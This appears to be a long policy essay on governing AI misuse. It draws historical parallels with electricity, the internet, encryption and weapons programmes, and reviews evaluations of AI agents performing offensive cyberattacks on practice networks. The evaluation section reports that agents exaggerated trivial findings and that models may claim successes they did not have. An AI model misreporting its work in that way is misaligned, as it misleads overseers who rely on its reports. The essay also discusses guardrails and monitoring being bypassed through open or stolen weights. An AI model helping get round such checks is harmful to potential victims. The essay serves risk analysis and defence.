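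So far, Narayanan and Kapoor have been right about the economy. The share of work hours assisted by AI grew by about half in 21 months, even though the effective compute behind the best models grew roughly 40-fold to 300-fold, depending on how fast algorithms improved. But AI is spreading much faster than electricity did. In 1899, 17 years after Edison's station opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories.

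Slow adoption gives hospital and bank regulators some time, though perhaps not enough. Amodei points out that AI can change beyond recognition in the several years Congress may take to pass a law. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, makes an exception for a sudden break in the trend, such as AI beginning to improve itself.

Criminals also don't have to retrain a workforce or pass a safety review. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts the argument about jobs but thinks AI's dangers justify restricting what companies release. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede that attackers can skip slow organisational adoption. They base their argument about misuse instead on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares.

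### Resilience instead of restriction

They call this preparation resilience. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the user will send it to customers or fraud victims, so they would put the main defences in email filters, browsers and operating systems. When worms began to spread across the internet, governments did not restrict access to computers. Software companies paid people to report flaws, tested their programs automatically and released fixes faster. Free tools have long found flaws on a scale no person could match, and people came to use them mainly for defence, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems.

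Narayanan and Kapoor also think that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would make society more fragile. A single leak or a cheaper training method could end the restriction, and a flaw in one widely used model would affect everything that depended on it.

Resilience has the great advantage of helping whether or not AI caused an attack, but somebody has to pay for it. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government has done little, and in November 2026 *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, by Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, still called resilience the most neglected defence. It also suits some harms better than others. A company can restore its computers from backups, but nobody can bring back the people an engineered virus kills, and the screening of DNA orders still has serious gaps. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access to advanced AI might help in the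 short run.

### How electricity became safer

Fire insurers did much of the early work to make electricity safe in the United States, because they paid for the damage when bad wiring caused a fire. New York's insurers issued wiring rules in the early 1880s. By 1895 the country had several conflicting codes, and insurers, engineers and electrical companies merged them into the National Electrical Code of 1897, which cities later wrote into law. William Merrill, an electrician who had inspected the wiring at the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago for insurers, founded the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. The laboratory tested products, and insurers could refuse to cover a building that used unsafe ones.

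State governments dealt separately with monopoly. Running competing wires down the same street was wasteful, so whichever company served an area could overcharge. In 1898 Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's main electricity company, proposed that states set prices and in return protect companies from competition. New York and Wisconsin gave commissions power over electric companies in 1907, and most states soon followed. Congress did not regulate the large interstate holding companies until 1935, after Insull's had collapsed and ruined many small investors.

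No single agency governed electricity, and for fire safety this worked well. A fire happens in a particular building, investigators can often trace it to a faulty wire or appliance, and the insurer loses money. Wiring that is safe this year will usually be safe next year.

Some uses of AI resemble electricity. When a self-driving car crashes, for instance, everyone knows who made it. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how Cruise, an aggressive developer, lost its licence and fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo. They contrast this with social media, where researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms cause and regulators have been slow to act. Electricity is a good precedent for an AI system that diagnoses patients, because the hospital is answerable for mistakes and has an insurer, but a poor one for a model that helps a criminal attack a stranger.

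Electricity may also be a guide to AI's military effects, which Narayanan and Kapoor leave out of their analysis. In *Engines of Power*, the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe argue that general-purpose technologies change armed forces broadly but slowly. Electricity improved communications, lighting, the control of ships' guns and the productivity of factories that supplied armies. The countries that gained most had strong electrical industries. This supports Horowitz and Kahn's claim that AI's value is continuous. But some changes can be sudden even when the effect on an army's overall strength is gradual. A new method of cyberattack, for example, can be used without first building new ships or factories.

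### The light touch on the internet

The American government paid for the internet's early development and then deliberately gave up control of it. In 1995 it handed the main research network over to private companies. Engineers continued to set technical standards through open discussion. The Clinton administration's *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* (1997) said that the private sector should lead and governments should avoid undue restrictions.

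Officials worried that rules made for telephones and broadcasting would stifle the young internet industry, whose future nobody could predict. Congress also wanted websites to be able to remove offensive material without fear of lawsuits. In 1995 a court had treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of its users' posts, partly because it moderated them. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, which protects websites from most liability for what their users post.

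Some US politicians wanted stricter rules for the internet. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed making it a crime to post bomb-making instructions online. Kapoor and Narayanan recount that the eventual law covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on showing "indecent" material to children online because the ban also restricted what adults could say.

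Vermeer thinks the early internet may be the best case of governance led by private companies, but it left harms. Security was so poor that by 2000 a 15-year-old could take leading shopping sites offline. Congress passed a privacy law for children in 1998 but still had not passed a general one for adults 25 years later. Private control also frustrated the government. When American officials wanted internet standards changed to make lawful wiretapping easier, the engineers' standards body refused.

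Vermeer connects these harms to the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology is easiest to change while it is new, when its harms are hardest to foresee. Vermeer thinks AI is different because people have discussed its dangers to human safety and national security from the beginning. Ignorance of the harms was a fair reason to hold back on regulation in the 1990s, but it is a much weaker reason for AI.

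### How the United States tried to control encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s it was mostly a government tool. Then academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried to stop public funding for such research. In 1977 an NSA employee warned an engineering society that a planned conference might break arms export rules.

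After bad publicity and hearings in Congress, the NSA began to talk openly with academics in 1979, and the two sides agreed on limited security reviews of research. Vermeer attributes the early success of encryption controls to this agreement. The agreement broke down as banks, shops and software companies came to need encryption and felt shut out of the decisions.

The US government treated strong encryption as a munition. From 1992, companies could easily export most encryption software only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A machine that could try every 40-bit key in one second would need about 18 hours for 56-bit keys and roughly 10 billion billion years for 128-bit keys, yet the longer key requires almost no extra computing from the user. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke a 40-bit message from Netscape's browser in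 eight days with about 120 computers. Foreign customers had good reason to buy elsewhere, and by 1999 researchers at George Washington University had found 805 foreign encryption products.

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which offered strong encryption but let the government keep a copy of each chip's key. Two federal agencies would each hold half of the key, and police with legal authority could obtain both halves. With each message, the chip sent data that let police identify the chip and recover the key. The next year Matt Blaze, a researcher at Bell Labs, found that the chip checked this data with a code of only 16 bits, or 65,536 possible values. In less than an hour, a computer could forge data that passed the check, so users could keep the strong encryption without letting police recover the key. Few people bought telephones with the chip.

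Meanwhile, strong encryption had already spread abroad through PGP, a free program that the programmer Phil Zimmermann released in 1991. Federal investigators spent three years considering whether he had illegally exported a munition, and dropped the case in 1996. Export rules covered software on a disk but not in a printed book, so MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995. Two years later, volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program.

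The courts also threatened the controls. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued for the right to publish an encryption program without a licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel agreed with him, reasoning that cryptographers use source code to express ideas. The court later decided to rehear the case, but the government was already relaxing the controls. In January 2000 the government let companies export most consumer encryption products, with keys of any length, after one review. It also let people publish encryption source code online if they notified the authorities.

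Vermeer thinks the controls very likely limited the spread of strong encryption, although the people security agencies worried about most could still get it. The controls also slowed its adoption by ordinary Americans and cost American companies sales. Weak "export-grade" encryption survived in technical standards and was still causing security flaws in 2015. The controls failed because one programmer could write a strong encryption program on an ordinary computer, anyone could copy it, and much of the economy needed encryption.

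### Open-weight models and scarce hardware

Open-weight AI models are the closest parallel to encryption software. If the US government banned their publication, copies would already be abroad, foreign developers would keep publishing, and American companies would complain of lost customers. The ban might also face a free speech challenge, though Bernstein's argument would be harder to make. The judges in his case stressed that people read source code to understand ideas, and nobody reads trillions of model weights that way.

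The parallel is much weaker for training. Zimmermann didn't need anyone's permission or equipment to write PGP, whereas a frontier model takes thousands of scarce chips and a lot of money. A government can therefore find the companies that train frontier models and require tests before they publish the weights, an opportunity it didn't have with encryption. But it can do this only within its own territory, and the best open-weight models come from China.

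Most frontier developers can also cut off their customers, as Anthropic did in June 2026, which no seller of encryption software could do.

### Which conditions describe AI in 2026?

Vermeer compares his four technologies on the conditions below. The two AI rows apply the same conditions to AI in 2026.

| | Security or safety risks | Dual-use | Hard to enter the field | Physical parts that governments can control |
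|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Yes | Less over time | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Training a frontier AI model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but fewer chips each year |
| Using a published AI model | Yes, for the most capable | Yes | No | Hardly any |

Vermeer rates genetic engineering as not dual-use because he considers the technology as it was at the time of Asilomar and treats biological weapons separately. His rating of "no" for the internet's risks is also debatable now, though it was reasonable when the internet began.

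Frontier training most resembles nuclear technology, and Vermeer thinks an international body might work in such a case if governments agree on the danger. Many everyday uses of AI, such as translating a menu, pose so little risk that light regulation like the internet's would be enough. A dangerous model that anyone can download matches encryption on every condition, and Vermeer warns against copying encryption controls.

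He suggests genetic engineering as a precedent for AI that is both dangerous and easy to obtain. But AI researchers lack the consensus biologists had in 1974 that the risks were worth taking seriously. Biologists also work with cell cultures and patients, which existing laws already covered, whereas a downloaded model involves no such physical material. Governments therefore have far more control over a dangerous model before its developer publishes the weights than afterwards, when they can do little except protect possible targets.

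## Why might AI make skilled harmful work cheap when earlier technologies did not?

If a government cannot recall a published AI model, it has to protect the people the model might be used to harm. This gets harder as more people become able to use the model for harm that normally takes skill. Few people could use earlier dangerous technologies because using them took something scarce besides information, mainly fissile material for the atomic bomb and experienced people working together for biological weapons. The argument that AI is different starts from the claim that it supplies practical skill in a form anyone can copy.

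### What three young physicists designed

In the spring of 1964, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked two physicists with new PhDs to design an atomic bomb using only published information. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment, after officials' name for the worry that one country after another would get the bomb. David Dobson and David Pipkorn began the work. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. They could use computers, but could communicate with their supervisors only in writing, so that the supervisors' facial expressions would not give them hints.

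The physicists needed about three person-years to design the bomb, even though they chose the harder of the two wartime designs, partly because it was a more interesting problem. James Frank, an experienced Livermore designer, told them afterwards that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang". According to the National Security Archive (2025), a non-profit that publishes declassified records, the project concluded that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon.

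Making the material would have been a far bigger job. By the experiment's estimate, a reactor and processing plants would have cost about $60 million, plus $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff.

The historian Alex Wellerstein doubts that the experiment proved even that the design would work. In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012), he points out that censors removed most of the technical assessment, and that in the surviving passages Livermore's reviewers thought the physicists were too confident about the size of the explosion. Frank also doubted that just any three physicists could have done as well, since these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. The experiment is fair evidence that secrecy about design would not stop a capable government, but much weaker evidence of what amateurs could do.

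### Skill that nobody wrote down

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that bomb-making also depends on tacit knowledge. In a newspaper article on the research, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they compare this practised skill to riding a bicycle. They recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them to work on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. Soviet scientists took slightly longer to copy the plutonium bomb than the Americans had taken to invent it, even though Klaus Fuchs had given them the design. Britain also took longer, although several of its scientists had worked on the original.

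The Soviet case is weaker evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge than it looks. The Soviet Union's first plutonium production reactor did not start until June 1948, so Soviet bomb designers could hardly have tested a bomb much before August 1949, however skilled they were. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge how much effort the plutonium took, and they accept that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly. Tacit knowledge probably matters more for making reliable weapons than for making a first one.

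For biological weapons, skill is a larger obstacle than material, because living material reproduces itself. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, studied past programmes, including the American and Soviet ones, and concluded that even gathering the right information and experts did not guarantee success. Her later essay, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, describes how a Russian institute sent its anthrax weapon to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan for production. The factory received samples and detailed instructions, but needed five years to make the weapon. The original team had to work alongside the factory's staff, and adapting the process to the new site took three years of further testing.

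Some of the missing skill belonged to individuals, who often did not know which of their habits mattered, and some belonged to whole teams and disappeared when the members separated. Both kinds are harder to build up in a secret programme, because measures that prevent detection also prevent people from learning from each other.

The Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo ran the most extensive known biological weapons programme of any private group. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and was willing to spend millions of dollars on weapons. Bleek reports in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the head of the biological programme had done doctoral work in virology and that another senior member was a doctor. In 1990 and 1993 the cult sprayed what it hoped was botulinum toxin or anthrax in and around Tokyo, apparently without harming anyone. One member fell into a tank of the supposed toxin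 and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning.

Aum had more success with chemistry. It released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 20 people and making thousands ill. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whose team interviewed cult members. He explained that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas someone with the right training in chemistry can follow the recipe.

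Bleek thinks bungling contributed as much to Aum's failures in biology as the difficulty of the task did. Senior members exaggerated their progress to please the cult's leader, and shelved the work several times because they feared the police. A more competent group might do better. But if Danzig is right, written advice helps most with work that is close to following instructions. Hacking is an extreme case, since nearly all of it happens on a computer.

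### Skill that anyone can copy

Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of explicit knowledge as knowledge that people can store and transfer "by impersonal means", such as documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge, by their definition, cannot be transferred this way. But if a model has learned to hack by practising on thousands of test systems, its skill can be copied even though nobody wrote it down and its developers may be unable to explain it, because the skill is stored in the model weights, which are a computer file.

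In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) called an AI system "efficient" if it does a task more quickly or cheaply than a person, and "scalable" if more computing power or copies let it do the task many more times. They expected such systems to let more people carry out a given attack, do so more often, and attack targets that had not been worth the effort.

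Their main example was spear phishing, sending a fraudulent message written for one victim. Ordinary phishing sends everyone the same message and makes money because it reaches so many people, although few respond. A tailored message works better, but someone skilled has to research the victim and write it. With AI, the attacker might not even need to speak the victim's language.

The important difference from earlier technologies is that AI may make it cheap to repeat work that takes fresh judgement each time. Ordinary software can be copied for free, which already made it cheap to repeat a fixed act, and unskilled people have used other people's hacking tools for decades. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes how the WannaCry program of 2017 spread by itself to computers around the world. Every copy locked the victim's files and demanded a ransom.

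The philosopher Nick Bostrom writes that "we were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard." In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. In that world, governments would have had to ban everyday materials and watch everyone, and a few people would probably still have destroyed many cities. Bostrom calls people who would do this even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual".

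The harder it is to destroy a city, the fewer people are both willing and able to do it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one person in ten million would destroy a city if they could, which is 800 people out of eight billion. If one person in 100,000 has the ability, and ability is unrelated to willingness, the expected number of people with both is 0.008. If one person in ten has the ability, the expected number is 80.

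People with the skills to do harm may be less willing to do it than others. The security expert Bruce Schneier argues in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) that murderous doctors and terrorist engineers are rare because their long training also instils an ethical code. Someone who gets the ability from an AI system skips that training, so they may not acquire the ethical code.

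Bostrom leaves open whether a technology like his easy bomb will ever exist. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that he had yet to see any data series showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage, whether with guns, germs or computers. This is a fair challenge, because if the argument is right, the trend should be measurable.

### When cheap preparation matters

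Most of the harm from cheap skill would probably come from many small acts. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a simple model of a hacker who wants money:

value of an attack = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of preparing the attack

To prepare a cyberattack, an attacker finds a flaw in some software and writes a program that exploits it. Suppose, with invented figures, that this preparation costs $20,000 and the attack earns $100 per victim. The attacker needs 200 victims to break even. If AI cuts the cost of preparation to $200, the attacker needs only two.

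This saving hardly matters to a criminal who attacks popular software. With 100,000 victims, the profit rises from $9.98 million to just under $10 million. But if a program has only 50 users, an attack on all of them goes from losing $15,000 to making $4,800. Cheap preparation therefore matters most to people who used to be safe because they weren't worth attacking.

Carlini and colleagues think this explains why criminals have mostly ignored software with few users. A flaw in a program with 10,000 users costs less to find than one in a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less. Criminals have also had to choose between attacking many people crudely and attacking a few with care, and the researchers expect AI to let them do both. An AI system's mistakes would matter little, because an attacker whose attempts fail 10% of the time loses only about 10% of the takings.

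Their formula counts the cost of dealing with each victim as a reduction in profit, and it leaves out the risk of punishment. With the two shown separately, the formula for the break-even point becomes:

victims needed = (preparation cost + expected punishment) ÷ (takings per victim − cost per victim)

Expected punishment is the chance of getting caught multiplied by what the attacker would pay to avoid the penalty. In the figures below, which are again invented, the attacker takes $100 from each victim.

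| Other costs | Victims needed if preparation costs $20,000 | Victims needed if preparation costs $200 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 2 |
| $90 per victim, for example to negotiate and launder the money | 2,000 | 20 |
| A 1% chance of a penalty the attacker would pay $500,000 to avoid | 250 | 52 |
| Both of these | 2,500 | 520 |
| $110 per victim | Never profitable | Never profitable |

When the risk of punishment is included, cutting the cost of preparation a hundredfold lowers the break-even point only about fivefold. If each victim costs the attacker more than the victim pays, cheaper preparation makes no difference.

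AI could reduce these other burdens too. Brundage and colleagues expected criminals to automate payments and their conversations with ransom victims. Murphy and Stone think AI will also make attackers harder to trace, because investigators often identify them by human habits, such as the hours they work and the code they reuse.

However, an attacker's profit is a poor measure of the harm they cause. WannaCry's victims paid only about $250,000 in ransom, but the attack caused more than $4 billion in losses. The model also describes some attackers poorly, because a government already has skilled hackers and the threat of prison does not deter a terrorist who expects to die.

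### Is skill what holds attackers back?

Making skill easier to acquire changes little if something else is scarce. A nuclear bomb still needs plutonium, however good the advice. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley similarly argues that in biology, AI can explain a procedure and suggest what went wrong, but a beginner cannot tell which suggestions are mistaken, and even correct instructions are no substitute for hands-on practice. Her argument is persuasive for work that a person has to do physically. It is much weaker where AI can do the whole job, as it increasingly can in hacking, because the attacker then doesn't need to learn the skill.

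Murphy and Stone argue that a shortage of skilled labour has been the main limit on hacking. Vulnerable companies far outnumber trained criminals, partly because well-paid software jobs attract people with the same talents. Consistent with this view, Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the National Cyber Security Centre has seen a sharp increase in AI-assisted attacks since September.

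The agency added that attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and gained no new capability from their tools. The marginal-cost argument predicts more attacks of familiar kinds at lower cost, so this lack of novelty does not show that AI has changed little. The stronger reasons for caution are that the rise covers less than three months and that investigators may have become better at recognising AI's involvement.

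If a lack of skill was limiting cybercrime, AI should cause attacks to spread to small firms and obscure software that criminals used to ignore, and police should catch more people with no technical background. In experiments, beginners with AI should complete whole tasks that beginners without it cannot. If criminals' use of AI grows but the number of victims does not, something other than skill was limiting them, perhaps the difficulty of laundering money or the fear of prison.

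### Defenders get cheap labour too

An AI system that finds software flaws for criminals can also find them for the people who maintain the software. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) use a model to suggest that as both sides invest more in finding flaws, attackers benefit at first and defenders benefit later. Attackers benefit at first because they need only one flaw that the defender has missed. But if a program has a limited number of flaws, a thorough defender eventually finds nearly all of them.

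As a simplified example, suppose a program has 20 flaws, and attackers and defenders each have a chance p of finding any given flaw, independently of each other. Defenders fix every flaw they find, so attackers are left with an average of 20 × p × (1 − p) flaws they can use.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws attackers can use, on average |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 90% | 1.8 |
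| 99% | 0.2 |

Cheap AI labour moves both attackers and defenders down the table, so security could get worse for a while and then much better. It will get better only if defenders use that labour too. If they still find only 10% of flaws while attackers find 90%, attackers have about 16 usable flaws.

Murphy and Stone think many companies will fall behind in this way. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. In 2017 the American credit agency Equifax failed for months to fix a flaw on one of its systems after a public warning, and intruders took records on about 148 million people. AI can find a flaw and write the repair, but someone at the company still has to make sure every affected machine gets it. New features also keep introducing new flaws.

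The pattern may not hold outside software. Garfinkel and Dafoe themselves doubt that it applies to missile defence. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable protein model may not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a somewhat weaker one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase that advantage. The report treats the overall balance between attack and defence as an open question.

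Andrew Lohn argues in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) that pushing the balance towards defence is more useful than working out whether attackers or defenders are ahead. This is good advice for software companies, but officials deciding whether to restrict a particular model still need some estimate of who would gain from its release.

If defenders are gaining, companies should be fixing newly announced flaws faster than criminals learn to exploit them, and a smaller share of attempted attacks should succeed. If Murphy and Stone are right, losses will rise mainly among firms that are slow to update.

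### Can providers refuse and monitor?

A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can check requests, refuse dangerous ones and close accounts, whereas the maker of a gun or a chemical rarely sees what the buyer does with it. EconoTimes' *Dell Security Chief Warns AI Lets Less Skilled Attackers Do More* (2026) reports on Anthropic's review of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Users of 560 of the accounts had worked on malicious software, and those of 54 had used the models to move through networks. Monitoring clearly catches some people, but nobody can tell from a count of banned accounts how many others went unnoticed.

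Even imperfect monitoring can discourage attackers. They have to disguise their requests and replace closed accounts, which raises the cost of preparation, and the provider may hold records that help the police. In the invented example above, a 1% risk of punishment was equivalent to a $5,000 cost for the attacker, 25 times the reduced cost of preparation.

Schneier expects guardrails to fail in the long run and monitoring to gain "a few months at best", because people will share open models that have neither. He exaggerates in calling these models already "just as good" as the leading ones, since those tested in 2026 were roughly four to seven months behind at hacking. But that lag is close to his estimate of the time monitoring would gain. The British agency also attributes the falling cost of attacks largely to hacking tools combined with either cheap open models or illegally resold access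 to AI models.

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model is not a simple alternative. As Schneier points out, doctors must learn how poisons work to treat poisoning, and a model must be able to find faults in code to repair them.

Investigators could record which model each attacker used, which would help show how much monitoring achieves. Stricter checks on customers could prevent many serious attacks if most of them rely on stolen or resold access to closed models. But if most attackers run open models on their own machines, those checks will do little, and new kinds of attack should become common soon after each capable open model appears.

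## How much cheaper has AI made hacking?

Among harms that require skill, hacking is the easiest to price because all the work happens on computers. Researchers can build a practice network, let an AI system attack it and add up what the attack cost. Two linked RAND studies show how quickly that cost has fallen.

### RAND's trial and retest

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned RAND to find out how much AI chatbots help people with limited hacking skills. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports the resulting randomised trial, which ran between September 2025 and January 2026 with 157 people, from novices to people with technical backgrounds. Half could use leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half worked without AI. The trial used three practice attacks,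 each a chain of tasks ending in a complete break-in.

AI raised the completion rate for the easiest attack by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack, so AI seems to have helped them get started more than finish. A model refused at least one request from half of the participants with AI, and 40% of those participants had to ask at least three more times.

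Most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance, but a trial of this size can easily miss a real effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that 48% of 40 novices with AI finished, compared with 30% of 40 without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −3 to 39 percentage points, which is compatible with no benefit or a very large one. The trial is therefore weak evidence that chatbots didn't help novices, but much better evidence that the chatbots of 2025 could not get ordinary people through a difficult attack.

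In April 2026 RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that can run commands on a computer by itself. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The people in the trial had up to eight hours for the harder ones. The researchers included no meaningful hacking knowledge in their instructions to the agent and stepped in only when a process froze.

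The models were newer than those in the trial, and an agent had replaced the chatbot. A novice with a chatbot had to understand each suggestion, try it, work out what had gone wrong and ask again, whereas the agent did all of this itself. RAND's comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes, but the result fits the argument that an attacker's own skill matters much less once AI can do the whole job.

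No novices took part in the retest, however. RAND concludes that anyone able to install Claude Code could now do the same, which is plausible, though a beginner might not notice that a process had frozen. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports contrary evidence from a hacking contest. It compares 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not, and finds large gains for experienced teams but worse results for less skilled ones. The teams were not randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Both results could be right if beginners benefit on problems an agent can finish alone and experts benefit on problems where it needs direction.

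The biggest omission from RAND's exercises is active defenders. Nobody was monitoring the practice machines or able to remove an intruder. Real attackers also have to choose a target, avoid arrest and turn a break-in into money. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders, although these tests would cost far more and their results would depend on the defenders' skill.

### What the cost comparisons count

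Goldman (2026) reported in *AI has made hacking cheap. That changes everything for business* that AI agents had done for under $50 what would cost close to $100,000 if human researchers did it. The test behind this comparison was *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, by the security companies Wiz Research and Irregular. They built ten practice websites based on real break-ins and tried three models from 2025 on them. All three solved the same nine. Six of these cost less than $1 per success and three cost $1–10, so all nine cost at most $36.

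The human figure is much less reliable because the study did not measure the cost of human labour. The $100,000 apparently comes from the bounties, or rewards for reporting a flaw, that the study lists for eight of the challenges. They total $92,300, including $12,000 for the one challenge the models failed. A bounty depends on how much a company values knowing about a flaw, not on how long someone took to find it. If an expert spent eight hours on each of the nine solved challenges at $100 an hour (invented figures), the human cost would be $7,200, and AI would be about 200 times cheaper rather than 2,000 times.

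Even a 200-fold reduction in cost is enormous, but it applies to only part of an attack. Wiz and Irregular left out the cost of building the agent, adapting it to a target and paying someone to supervise it. When they asked the agents to search a whole group of sites, each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much, and the agents found fewer flaws. Each challenge also contained a hidden code that proved the agent had succeeded. Without one, agents tended to exaggerate trivial findings. In a real investigation, an agent worked for an hour without discovering how an intruder had got into a company's system, while a person found out in about five minutes.

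Low reliability matters less to an attacker than to most customers. On three of the challenges, the agents succeeded in only 30–60% of attempts, but each attempt cost about $2. Even at a 30% success rate, five attempts have an 83% chance of at least one success.

### Attacks on simulated company networks

A break-in at a company usually takes many steps across several machines. AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore test models on simulated company networks. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the NCSC reported in March 2026 that the best public models had gone in 18 months from making almost no progress on such an attack to completing more than half of it. A full attempt cost about £65. None of the models completed the whole attack, and their activity was fairly easy to detect.

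The next month a model did finish. AISI's simulated network "The Last Ones" requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed all of them in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of the same model doubled that, and also finished a second network, "Cooling Tower", according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

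| Reported in 2026 | Model | Network | Complete break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best public models | Simulated company network | None |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| July | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 |
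| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run |

These results allow a rough estimate of the cost of a longer attack. If an attempt cost £65 and six in ten succeeded, a complete break-in would cost about £110 on average. An expert paid £60 an hour (an invented rate) would cost £1,200 for 20 hours, about 11 times as much. If the strongest models cost five times as much to run, the expert would cost only about twice as much as the AI. So AI may have cut the cost of a long attack much less than the cost of finding a single flaw. But a criminal can start a hundred AI attempts at once, and would struggle to hire that many experts.

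AISI also tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by the time an expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which raised the implied annual growth from less than threefold to almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The estimates are uncertain because they rest on few models and only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more.

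The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and their designers had planted a route through each. AISI built Zero Energy to be harder, with stronger security controls and no planted route. It imitates the network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had broken in without human help.

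The NCSC responded the same day by telling organisations to reassess their risks, expose less to the internet and install security updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the result shows what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get them to do. Someone who stole the weights would avoid OpenAI's monitoring and might also be able to remove the refusals.

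The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* describes a test on a defended network, in which the American contractor Booz Allen gave each of 18 models a machine to attack from and no supporting software. Booz Allen judged their progress from security logs, because models may claim successes they did not have. Only Claude Mythos completed a full attack. But Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* warns that software connecting a model to tools and memory can greatly improve its performance, so the other 17 may be more dangerous than their results suggest. Booz Allen sells cyber services to the American government and has an interest in the threat looking serious, though its warning is consistent with RAND's experience of moving from a chatbot to an agent.

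### How much AI has contributed to real attacks

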